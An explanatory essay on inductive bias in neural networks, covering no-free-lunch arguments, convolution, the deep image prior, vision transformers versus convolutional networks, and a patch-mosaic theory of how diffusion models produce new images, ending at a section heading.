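# Architecture and learning rules as general knowledge in neural networks

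## What a neural network assumes before it sees data

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers using many adjustable numbers called weights. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the input might be the brightness of 784 pixels, and the output might be ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Layers of small units compute the output from the input. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed operation to the sum (often replacing negative values with zero), and passes the result on. Networks that predict the shapes of proteins and networks that write text are built the same way but differ greatly in size.

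A network's architecture specifies which units connect, which connections share a weight and which operations the units apply. It stays fixed during training, which changes only the weights. The weights usually start at random values, and a learning rule, nearly always a form of gradient descent, then adjusts them. The rule measures the error in the network's outputs on some training examples, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The aim is generalisation, meaning correct outputs for cases that were not in the training data. A network that only stored its examples would get them all right but fail on new cases, such as an unfamiliar image of a handwritten 7.

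The examples alone do not determine what the output for that next 7 should be. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word bias for whatever else determines it. His definition, quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), was "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. The usual term is now inductive bias, which is unrelated to unfairness. A neural network's inductive bias is everything other than the training data that determines which function training produces.

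*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) gives a toy example in which a learner has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays and a small red sphere that rolls off. If the learner is biased towards describing blocks by size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it uses only shape, it will conclude that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both conclusions fit both examples, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere.

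### Restrictions and preferences

An inductive bias can work as a restriction, so that a network cannot represent some functions whatever its weights. A straight line, for example, cannot fit a curve however much data is available. A bias can also work as a preference, so that training favors some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins distinguished a "representational" bias, which fixes the set of candidates, from a "procedural" one, which fixes the order in which they are searched. In their terms, a restriction is strong if it leaves few candidates and correct if the true answer is among them. A strong, incorrect restriction is the worst case because more data cannot correct it.

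Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how a preference can replace a restriction. Take a polynomial

$$f(x) = w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots + w_Jx^J.$$

The traditional way to stop a polynomial from fitting noise is to keep its degree $J$ small, such as 2. Wilson instead allows a large $J$ and adds to the error on the data a penalty of $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, with $\gamma$ greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more. If the data lie on a straight line, many high-order curves pass through them, but the line has a smaller penalty. If the data bend, the better fit outweighs the penalty for using higher powers. Wilson tried three models on three problems of differing complexity, with training sets of various sizes: a 2nd-order polynomial, a plain 15th-order one and a 15th-order one with the penalty. The penalised model did as well as or better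 than the other two throughout. The problems were small, made up and suited to the penalty, but they show that a learner can keep a huge range of functions available without overfitting (fitting the training examples closely but failing on new ones).

Large networks seem to depend mostly on preferences of this sort. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, argues that the hard limits on what a large network can compute affect its inductive bias less than the soft constraints within those limits. Two of the critics, Rawski and Heinz, doubt that this distinction makes sense for learning. It is clear at least in the polynomial example, where one model cannot produce a cubic and the other can but tends not to.

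### Why some bias is unavoidable

A neural network cannot generalize from examples alone, without prior assumptions, and a short counting argument shows why. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) presents the argument using functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number in the same range. An unknown function returns 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11, and the task is to predict what it returns at 0.

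Most people would guess 0, from the identity function $f_1(x) = x$. But the cubic

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

also fits, where "mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. At each of the three observed points one of the brackets is zero, so the function returns $x$. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9.

Many functions besides these two fit the three observations. Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, and the function could take any of 19 values at each, so $19^{16}$ functions fit, about 288 quintillion. If we fix the value at 0 to be 7, fifteen inputs remain free, which leaves $19^{15}$ functions, about 15 quintillion. The count is the same whichever of the 19 values we choose, so the three observations don't favor any of them.

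The argument does not depend on the number 19. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the learner has observed $m$ of the inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations, and for any unobserved input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give any particular output. A learner that has only the examples must make the same prediction whichever of these functions is the true one, because the examples are identical in every case. Its prediction is therefore right for exactly one in $k$ of them, the same rate as blind guessing. This is a no-free-lunch theorem, and the counting above proves it. With two possible outputs, the rate is 50%, the average accuracy on unseen cases that Wolpert and Schaffer proved for every learner in the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) starts from this result.

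A learner that starts by giving every function equal probability learns nothing from the three observations beyond the three points themselves. Afterward, it still gives each possible value at 0 a probability of one in 19.

Family size alone does not favor the identity over $f_2$. A good fit from a small family is less likely to be luck, and this arithmetic has only 361 straight lines, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that $f_2$ also belongs to a family of 361, the functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. Choosing the lines works if the true function is the identity and fails if it is $f_2$, and the reverse holds for these cubics. The second family is contrived, since they built it after looking at the data, but without a prior preference for lines the two families have equal formal standing. A preference for low degree can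 also fail on functions that are very easy to describe, such as the one that returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest.

Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) state the trade-off as a conservation law in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*. They define a method's bias towards a target as its average chance of hitting that target minus the chance of hitting it by uniform random sampling. These biases sum to zero over all targets of the same size, so a method that does better than random sampling on some targets must do worse on others. A method with zero bias towards a target does no better on it than random sampling.

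### Where the bias sits

The bias in a neural network can come from its architecture, its starting weights and its learning rule. A network with two inputs and two weights can illustrate all three. Let its output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and let the only training example have inputs (1, 1) and correct output 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, so it doesn't determine the output for a new input, (1, 0), which is $w_1$.

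| Architecture | Starting weights | Learning rule | Final weights | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights forced to be equal | Any equal pair | Gradient descent | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Weights free | 0, 0 | Gradient descent | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Weights free | 1, 0 | Gradient descent | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Weights free | 0, 0 | Adjust the first weight only | 2, 0 | 2 |

Only the top row involves a restriction. In the second row, the weights could be 2 and 0, or 50 and −48, but gradient descent starting from zero never reaches these values because it changes both weights by equal amounts here.

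A network with enough units can approximate practically any function, so the architecture of a large network rules out little. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it misleading to cite this as the reason networks work, as people often do, since the same is true of histograms. An architecture can still favor some functions by making them much easier to reach than others. On the learning rule, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) reports experiments in which something other than the number of units kept networks from overfitting, and suggests that training implicitly keeps the overall size of the weights small. In the two-weight network, gradient descent from zero does this, finding the pair closest to zero among all those that add up to 2. For deep networks, the paper offered the idea as a conjecture, partly by analogy with a simpler problem.

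### Counting the bits

The natural measure of the size of such a bias is description length, the number of bits needed to write something in a stated code. Copying out a string of a million zeros takes a million bits, but a very short program can print it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it.

Counting again shows that most strings have no short program. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of at most $n-k$ bits, so at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of the strings can be shortened by $k$ bits or more. For example, at most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. No general procedure finds the shortest program, but any program that produces the string gives an upper limit on the shortest length, so Wilson can use the size of a model's compressed file as an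 upper bound on the model's complexity.

The answer depends on the code. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of *Hamlet*. One can point to the play with its full text, with a compressed file if the reader has the software to unpack it, or with the words "Text of Hamlet" if the reader knows where to find a copy. Each description is shorter than the one before because the reader already has more. Between two general-purpose programming languages, the difference is at most the length of a translator from one to the other, which is negligible for a huge file and can be decisive for a tiny one. (Whether any choice of code would make simplicity objective is a separate dispute, which comes up with untrained networks.)

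The weights of a current language model take up far more space than the code that defines its architecture. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro along with code for running it. The main code file, which lays out the architecture, takes 38.6 kilobytes, or about 310,000 bits, and the whole code folder takes 76.3 kilobytes, or about 610,000 bits. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* page. Many of them belong to "experts", blocks of the network that are not all used at once, so only 49 billion weights are active at a time. According to the notes to tiny-random's *deepseek-v4*, a miniature copy for debugging, each expert weight is stored in 4 bits and most of the others in 8. Even if every weight took only 4 bits, the total would be 6.4 trillion bits, roughly ten million times the size of the code folder. Moonshot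 AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is larger still, with 2.8 trillion weights.

This is what "few general rules, many specific weights" means, though the comparison is rough in several ways. The code in DeepSeek's folder runs the model but does not train it, so the count leaves out the learning rule. The code also relies on Python and its libraries, much as the short description of *Hamlet* relies on a library. The conclusion still holds, because a program a hundred times longer would be some 100,000 times shorter than the weights. A more serious caveat is that file size is only an upper limit on how much information the weights contain, and plenty of that information is general in the everyday sense, such as grammar. The code holds the part of the model that stays the same whatever text it trains on.

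### When a bias counts as knowledge

A bias can reasonably be called knowledge if it improves prediction across many tasks in the world as it is. Being short and applying everywhere is not enough, because "always prefer the cubic" meets both conditions. Gordon and desJardins use the word more narrowly, reserving "knowledge" for information that helps someone choose a bias.

Whether a network's bias is knowledge depends on the world as much as on the network. The learner that sorted blocks by shape was right about the blue sphere because spheres roll. If magnets had held the blue blocks in place, the learner that sorted by colour would have been right, with no change to either learner. So inspecting the network alone cannot establish that its bias is knowledge. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) similarly describes the advantages of one architecture over another as highly dependent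 on the data and the task. The bias has to be tested on more than one kind of real problem.

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that such trials would show no overall advantage for any learner if all functions occurred equally often in the world. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they do not. Almost any set of labels drawn uniformly at random is incompressible, but they could use trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried, both images and tables, well below the size of a plain listing. They also took tables of data from areas such as click prediction and airline delays, rearranged the rows into images and fed them to networks designed for vision. The tables have no spatial layout for such a network to exploit, yet the accuracy guarantees that the researchers could prove from the compressed size of the trained networks accounted for most of the measured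 performance. At least part of a vision network's bias is therefore not specific to vision. Past success of this kind cannot prove that the next problem will be similar, because the counting argument applies to sequences of problems as well as sequences of numbers.

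## Convolution: one small filter used across a whole image

Convolution is a rule for building a layer of a neural network. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image, and its weights stay the same at every position. In the example below, the image on the left is black (0) except for a bright block (9). The filter is in the middle and the output is on the right.

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&9&9\\0&0&9&9\\0&0&9&9\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&18&0\\0&18&0\\0&9&0\end{pmatrix}$$

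The filter starts over the four pixels at the top left. It multiplies each pixel by the weight lying on it and adds up the products, which gives 0. One step to the right, it covers 0 and 9 in both rows, and the sum is −0 + 9 − 0 + 9 = 18. After another step it covers four 9s, and the products cancel to 0. The other rows work the same way. This filter therefore marks where the image turns from dark to bright, going from left to right. A convolutional layer normally has several filters, each producing its own output grid, and the filters of the next layer slide over those grids.

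Convolution relies on two assumptions about images. The first, locality, is that nearby pixels matter together, so each output depends only on a small patch. The second, weight sharing, is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so a filter that is useful in one part of the image is useful in the others.

Either assumption can be false. Suppose the pixels of every image in a collection were scrambled in the same way. A fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every pixel, would lose nothing, because its weights could be rearranged to match. A convolutional layer's weights could not be, and neighbouring pixels would no longer be closely related. Convolution is a strong restriction in the sense of the previous section, and it suits photographs because they roughly satisfy both assumptions.

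### Why shifting the input shifts the output

Write $x(i,j)$ for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $w(a,b)$ for the weights of the filter. The output is $y(i,j)=\sum_{a,b}w(a,b)\,x(i+a,j+b)$. Now move the image down by $s$ rows and right by $t$ columns, so that $x'(i,j)=x(i-s,j-t)$. The new output is

$$y'(i,j)=\sum_{a,b}w(a,b)\,x'(i+a,j+b)$$
$$=\sum_{a,b}w(a,b)\,x(i+a-s,j+b-t)=y(i-s,j-t),$$

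which is the old output moved by the same amount. This property is called shift equivariance. The proof needs $w$ to be the same at every position, but it doesn't use the size of the filter, so the property comes from weight sharing alone. If the network then averages each output grid over all positions, the result no longer depends on where the pattern was, which suits a network that only has to name the object in a picture.

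The proof assumes the image has no borders, but real images have them. To keep the output as large as the input, engineers usually surround the image with zeros. On a uniformly bright image, the example filter would then give a false edge response of 18 down the left side, where the picture ends.

Strides break the property too. A stride of 2 computes the output only at every second position. If the full output along a row is 0, 18, 0, 0, a stride of 2 keeps the first and third values and the edge disappears. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 18, 0 and the stride keeps 0 and 18. Pooling, which replaces each small block of outputs with its largest value, has a similar effect. With blocks of two, the row 0, 18, 18, 0 becomes 18, 18, but after a shift of one pixel the row is 0, 0, 18, 18 and becomes 0, 18. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition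 Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) lists border effects and pooling among the reasons networks are less equivariant than their designers intended.

### Fifty-four weights instead of 3.7 million

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses a small network whose first layer slides six 3-by-3 filters over a 28-by-28 image. Each filter has nine weights, so the layer has 54. It produces six 28-by-28 grids, or 4,704 outputs. A fully connected layer from 784 pixels to 4,704 outputs would need 784 × 4,704 = 3,687,936 weights, about 68,000 times as many.

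Sharing reduces the number of weights more than locality does. With locality alone, each of the 4,704 outputs would have its own nine weights, for a total of 42,336 (ignoring the borders), which is 87 times fewer than in the fully connected layer. Sharing those weights across all 784 positions divides the total by 784, leaving 54. The whole network still has 75,958 weights, because the next layer is fully connected and holds 75,264 of them.

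The rule does not fix the values of the 54 weights. In the 2-by-2 example, putting −1 in both upper cells and 1 in both lower ones makes the filter detect horizontal edges, and putting ¼ in all four makes it blur the image. Gradient descent sets the values using data. Pakman and colleagues trained the same architecture on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, and the filters could learn different values each time. Researchers reuse larger architectures in the same way. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) uses ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network best known for classifying everyday photographs, to sort images of the digestive tract into eight classes.

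### The deep image prior: restoring a picture without training data

If convolution contains knowledge about images, some of it should show up in a network that has never trained on a collection of images. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, tested this. They took a convolutional network with two million random weights, gave it a fixed block of random noise as input, and used gradient descent to make its output match a single damaged photograph. If $z$ is the noise, $x_0$ the damaged picture and $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, the procedure reduces

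$$\|f_\theta(z)-x_0\|^2.$$

They stopped partway through, when the output looked like a clean version of the photograph, because continuing to the end would only have reproduced the damage.

They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a score in decibels that rises by 3 whenever the squared error halves. On nine colour images with added noise of standard deviation 25 (on a brightness scale of 0 to 255), the untrained network reached 29.22 after 1,800 steps. Noise at this level gives a score of about 20.2, so the network had removed roughly seven eighths of the squared error. Averaging the outputs of the last steps and of two runs raised the score to 31.00, between the 30.26 and 31.42 of two methods designed by hand.

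In a test of enlarging small pictures fourfold, ordinary interpolation scored 28.43 on a standard set of five images, the untrained network 29.90 and a network trained on many images 32.10. On a second set of fourteen, the scores were 26.05, 27.00 and 28.53. By this measure, the untrained network achieved about 40% of the trained network's improvement over interpolation without any training images. The method also filled in pictures with half their pixels missing, and beat an earlier technique on all eleven test images. Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect it to fill a large hole in a face, since the architecture contains no information about faces.

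### Why it works, and when to stop

A network of this size can reproduce almost any picture, including noise. Ulyanov and colleagues therefore compared how quickly it fitted a photograph, the photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels scrambled, and pure noise. It fitted the first two much faster. The scrambled photograph has the same pixel values as the original, so the difference in speed must come from their arrangement. In the previous section's terms, this is a preference, and it shows only in the order in which gradient descent fits things.

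Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, explained the order for a simplified two-layer network. One can write any picture as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. After $\tau$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent has fitted approximately

$$1-(1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^\tau$$

of wave $i$. The number $\sigma_i$ depends on the filter, and for the usual filters it falls quickly as the waves get finer. Suppose $\eta\sigma_i^2$ is 0.1 for a coarse wave and 0.001 for a fine one. After 50 steps the network has fitted 99.5% of the coarse wave and 5% of the fine one; after 5,000 steps it has fitted over 99% of both. Photographs consist mostly of coarse waves, whereas noise has equal amounts of all of them. Stopping at 50 steps would therefore keep most of the picture and little of the noise. If the picture uses only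 the $p$ coarsest of $n$ waves, they proved that stopping at the right time leaves an error of at most a constant times $p/n$ of the noise.

They traced the effect to the way image-producing networks enlarge small grids into bigger ones, usually by interpolating between neighbouring values. Interpolation is a convolution with a filter that training never changes. Networks with only these fixed filters fitted an image much faster than they fitted noise. With trainable filters, the gap was small and disappeared as the number of weights grew.

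Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Upsampling*, went further and shrank every trainable filter to a single pixel, so that only the enlarging steps mixed neighbouring pixels. The network still removed noise, but it did much worse without the enlarging steps. Trainable 3-by-3 filters alone also removed some noise, but larger networks fitted the noise sooner. The best results came from combining 3-by-3 filters with enlarging steps.

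Ulyanov and colleagues connected their results with weight sharing, which makes patches in different parts of a picture resemble each other. But the later experiments suggest that much of the effect comes from a further assumption, smoothness, which is built into the particular values in the fixed filter. The deep image prior is still good evidence that an architecture can carry knowledge about images, but I would not count all of it in favour of locality and sharing.

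The method's weak point is that the user has to choose when to stop. In *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025) show that the output for a noisy photograph of peppers was best at step 340 and had picked up the noise by step 2,500. They also restored four photographs of cats from identical starting weights, and the best step differed between photographs. Finding the best step exactly requires the clean picture, which the user doesn't have.

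Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, first consider having a second photograph of the same scene with independent noise. The average squared difference between the network's output and this photograph equals the true error plus a constant, the strength of the noise, so both are lowest at the same step. A second photograph rarely exists, so they use substitutes. One method compares the restored version of one colour channel with the noisy version of the most similar other channel. On 100 noisy pictures of urban scenes, this method stopped on average 0.18 decibels short of the best achievable score, compared with 2.75 for an earlier method that tracks how much the output fluctuates. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Spectral Prior*, instead compare the output with the damaged picture frequency by frequency,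 and report that this removes the need to stop early.

No single network suits every picture. Liu and colleagues found that deep networks blur fine textures, while wide, shallow ones keep the detail but fit noise more readily in simple pictures. The method is still used where training images are scarce. Alkhouri and colleagues describe a variant for MRI scans that can outperform generative methods trained on data.

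### Vision transformers and the data they needed in 2020

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) ran the opposite experiment in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, removing the assumption to see how much data would make up for it. Their vision transformer, or ViT, cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An operation called self-attention then updates each list using a weighted average over all 196 patches. The weights depend on what the patches contain, so a distant patch can count as much as an adjacent one. A learned code marks each patch's position, but at the start of training these codes hold no information about which patches are neighbours. ViT keeps some weight sharing, because the same weights process every patch, but it assumes locality only within a patch.

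"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared vision transformers (ViTs) with convolutional ResNets by training both on image collections of three sizes, then training them further on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object. When the initial training used ImageNet's own 1.3 million images, the ViTs were less accurate than the ResNets. When it used 303 million images, the largest ViT reached 88.55% accuracy, against 87.54% for a large ResNet, with about a quarter of the computing time. The paper also tested random subsets of the largest collection. A ViT that took slightly less computation to run than ResNet50 did much worse than it after training on 9 million images, but better after training on 90 million or more.

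The trained ViTs had learned part of what their design lacked. Neighbouring patches ended up with similar position codes, as did patches in the same row or column. In the early layers, some attention units used only nearby patches, much as a convolution does, while others used most of the image. ViTs still seem to fall short of convolutional networks, though. Bruintjes and colleagues measured shift equivariance inside six trained networks and found less of it in the early and middle layers of a ViT and a related design than in four convolutional networks.

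The figure of tens of millions of images depends on how the transformer is trained. In the subset experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues deliberately used the same training settings throughout, with no extra measures against overfitting on the small subsets. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a follow-up called DeiT soon reduced the data requirement, partly by training the transformer to imitate a convolutional network. This imitation also brings back the convolutional assumption.

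Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, also helps. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) compares a basic training procedure with a modern one on small datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, the modern procedure raised accuracy from 48.53% to 63.38% without changing the architecture.

A difference remains when networks are trained only on ImageNet. *MAPS* (2026) lists accuracies for publicly available networks of this kind. ConvNeXt-Base, a modernised convolutional network, reaches 84.06%, and Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, reaches 83.58%. A ViT of about the same size as ConvNeXt-Base reaches 81.07%, and one with three and a half times as many weights reaches 79.66%. Both designs with built-in locality are ahead, but the training procedures differed, so the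 gaps are only indicative.

### How the two compare now

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". It would follow that convolution is a handicap once data is plentiful, and the evidence for that is weak. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, found it as good as or better than Swin transformers of similar size, including after training on a larger collection. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images. Their best one reached 90.4% on ImageNet, after some 110,000 core-hours of training on Google's chips. The ViTs they compared it with had reached 90.2% to 90.45%, at an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours on the same chips. (Whether scale can replace built-in structure more generally is a question for the section on molecules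 and proteins.)

*DINOv3* (2025) includes a more recent comparison. Meta trained a ViT with 7 billion weights on unlabelled images and then trained smaller networks of both kinds to imitate it. In the table, ImageNet-ReaL is ImageNet with corrected labels, ObjectNet tests recognition on images unlike the usual training photographs, and ADE20k requires a label for every pixel. Higher scores are better.

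| Network | Billions of operations per 512-by-512 image | ImageNet-ReaL | ObjectNet | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 81 | 89.2 | 61.3 | 46.3 |
| ViT-Base | 216 | 89.3 | 64.1 | 51.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 152 | 89.4 | 65.2 | 47.8 |
| ViT-Large | 721 | 90.2 | 74.8 | 54.9 |

At equal size, the ViTs score higher in every column but use roughly three to five times as much computation. ConvNeXt-Large is a fairer match for ViT-Base. It is slightly better at naming objects and uses less computation, but it is clearly worse at labelling pixels. The teacher was also a ViT, which may have given the ViT students an advantage.

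Results on medical images are also mixed, though convolution does rather better. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) compared ConvNeXt-B with a ViT on 816,183 chest X-rays. At 512 by 512 pixels, starting from DINOv3's weights, ConvNeXt-B matched or beat the ViT on all six collections of adult X-rays, by at most about two points and often by much less. On children's X-rays, the two did not differ significantly. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, ResNet50 and a ViT differed by 0.43 percentage points on 4,000 images of the digestive tract, too small a difference to show which was more accurate, but the ViT had 3.6 times as many weights and took about four times as long to train.

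In both medical comparisons, the networks started from weights already trained on other images. The ViT could have learned from those images that neighbouring patches belong together, so the near-equal scores do not show that it could have learned this from a few thousand X-rays or endoscopy pictures alone.

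## Image generators: two rules that account for new pictures

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. Unlike the deep image prior, which cleaned up a single photograph without any training images, it trains on a whole collection. At each training step, the software adds random noise of a randomly chosen strength to an image from the collection and feeds the result to a network called a denoiser. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the clean original.

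To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly. Let $x$ be the current picture, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in it, and $D(x)$ the denoiser's output. One step lowers the noise to $\sigma'$:

$$x' = D(x) + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,\bigl(x - D(x)\bigr).$$

Halving the noise moves the picture halfway towards the denoiser's output. At first that output is a blur, close to the average training image, but it sharpens as the noise falls. The last step, with $\sigma'=0$, returns $D(x)$ itself. (Many diffusion models also shrink the pixel values as they add noise, which complicates the formulas but not the argument.)

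### Why the ideal denoiser can only copy

The denoiser with the lowest possible training error has an exact formula. Suppose the training images are $x_1,\dots,x_N$. A noisy picture $x$ could have come from any of them, and the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, with each image counted according to the probability that $x$ came from it:

$$D(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,x_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\|x-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

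Suppose there are two training images, and a noisy picture's squared distance is 10 from the first and 12 from the second. If $\sigma^2$ is 10, the first image's share $p_1$ is about 52%, so the output is nearly an even blend. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.1, $p_1$ is 99.995%.

Each step moves the picture towards the training images with the largest shares, which makes those shares larger still. As the noise vanishes, one image's share approaches 1 and the picture becomes that image. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, ran this ideal denoiser on five image collections. The average distance from its pictures to the nearest training image was 0.000 on all five, compared with 0.067 to 0.103 for an ordinary trained network.

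So a network that produces new pictures has not reached the minimum of its training error. It must also miss that minimum in a particular way, since most ways of missing it would produce blur or garbage.

### Locality, then equivariance

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025; first posted in December 2024) traces the failure to convolution. It derives the best denoiser that obeys convolution's two constraints, locality and shift equivariance.

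Under locality, the output at pixel $q$ can depend only on a patch of the noisy picture around $q$, written $x_{\Omega(q)}$. The total squared error is a sum over pixels, so one can find the best output for each pixel separately. It is again an average over the training images, but now the shares depend only on how well the patches match:

$$D_q(x)=\sum_i p_i^{q}\,x_i(q),\qquad p_i^{q}\propto e^{-\|x_{\Omega(q)}-x_{i,\Omega(q)}\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

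Here $\propto$ means the shares are scaled to add up to 1. In the ideal denoiser, every pixel uses the same shares, so the whole picture ends up as one training image. In this formula the shares differ from pixel to pixel, so a face can take its left eye from one training image and its chin from another.

With locality alone, the left eye still has to come from the same position in some training image. An equivariant denoiser applies the same function everywhere, so patches from all positions count:

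$$D_q(x)=\sum_{u} p_u^{q}\,u(0),\qquad p_u^{q}\propto e^{-\|x_{\Omega(q)}-u\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $u$ runs over every patch of the right size in every training image, and $u(0)$ is its central pixel. Imposing equivariance has the same effect as augmenting the training data with every possible shift. Equivariance without locality would yield only shifted copies of the training images. Kamb and Ganguli also allowed for the zeros around an image by comparing a patch that overlaps the border only with training patches that overlap it in the same way.

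These formulas contain no trained weights. Given the training images and a patch size, they turn noise into pictures. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, every pixel of the finished picture equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches the area around that pixel. They call the result a patch mosaic.

### How many pictures two images can make

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can return only these two. With 3-by-3 patches, the restricted denoiser can return any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

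Some of these pictures are striped. In a 32-by-32 picture whose edges wrap around, the columns can be grouped into 16 adjacent pairs, with each pair coloured black or white. At least six of the nine pixels in every patch then have the same colour as the central one, so all $2^{16}$ = 65,536 striped pictures qualify. A 4-by-4 black square without its corners also passes the test on a white background, and the picture has room for 36 such spots with a gap between them. Each spot can be present or absent, so two training images give $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, spotted pictures.

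Learning small patches also takes far less data. There are $2^{1024}$ possible black-and-white pictures with 1,024 pixels but only $2^9 = 512$ possible 3-by-3 patches, so a modest collection can include most of the patches that matter but almost none of the possible pictures. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives the same two restrictions for models whose pixels take a fixed set of values. It finds that on small datasets the effect fades as the patches or the number of values grow, and that copying returns once a patch covers the whole image.

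### The test against trained networks

The theory does not predict the patch size, which changes as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli therefore fitted it to the trained networks, choosing at each noise level the size whose output best matched the network's. This was the only quantity they fitted. The best patches were large at first and 3 by 3 at the end. Lukoianov and colleagues repeated the fit for their own network on 32-by-32 photographs and found patch widths of 32, 32, 32, 29, 25, 17, 13, 9, 7 and 3 over ten steps.

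Kamb and Ganguli tested two kinds of convolutional network: a ResNet and a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it. The training images were small photographs (CIFAR-10), clothing (FashionMNIST), handwritten digits (MNIST) and faces (CelebA). They gave the network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel, using 100 pictures for each combination. They measured the match with r-squared, the share of the variation in one picture's pixel values that the other accounts for. A value of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the medians.

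| Training images | ResNet, restricted denoiser | ResNet, ideal denoiser | U-Net, restricted denoiser | U-Net, ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late steps the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

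Many image generators also contain self-attention, which is not local. For a U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. The network's picture often looked like the mosaic with a coherent object carved out of it, so locality explains much of the output but not what makes the object coherent.

The U-Net's result on faces is a different kind of exception, because the 0.90 in the table comes from the formula with locality only, and adding equivariance lowered it to 0.85. Any input pixel can affect any output pixel in this U-Net, so the network can locate each pixel by its distance to the borders. In the ResNet, an output pixel depends on an area of at most 17 by 17 pixels. The same U-Net design showed no sign of using position away from the borders on the other three collections. The difference seems to come from the images,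 since eyes and mouths have regular positions in CelebA.

### Whether locality comes from the network or the images

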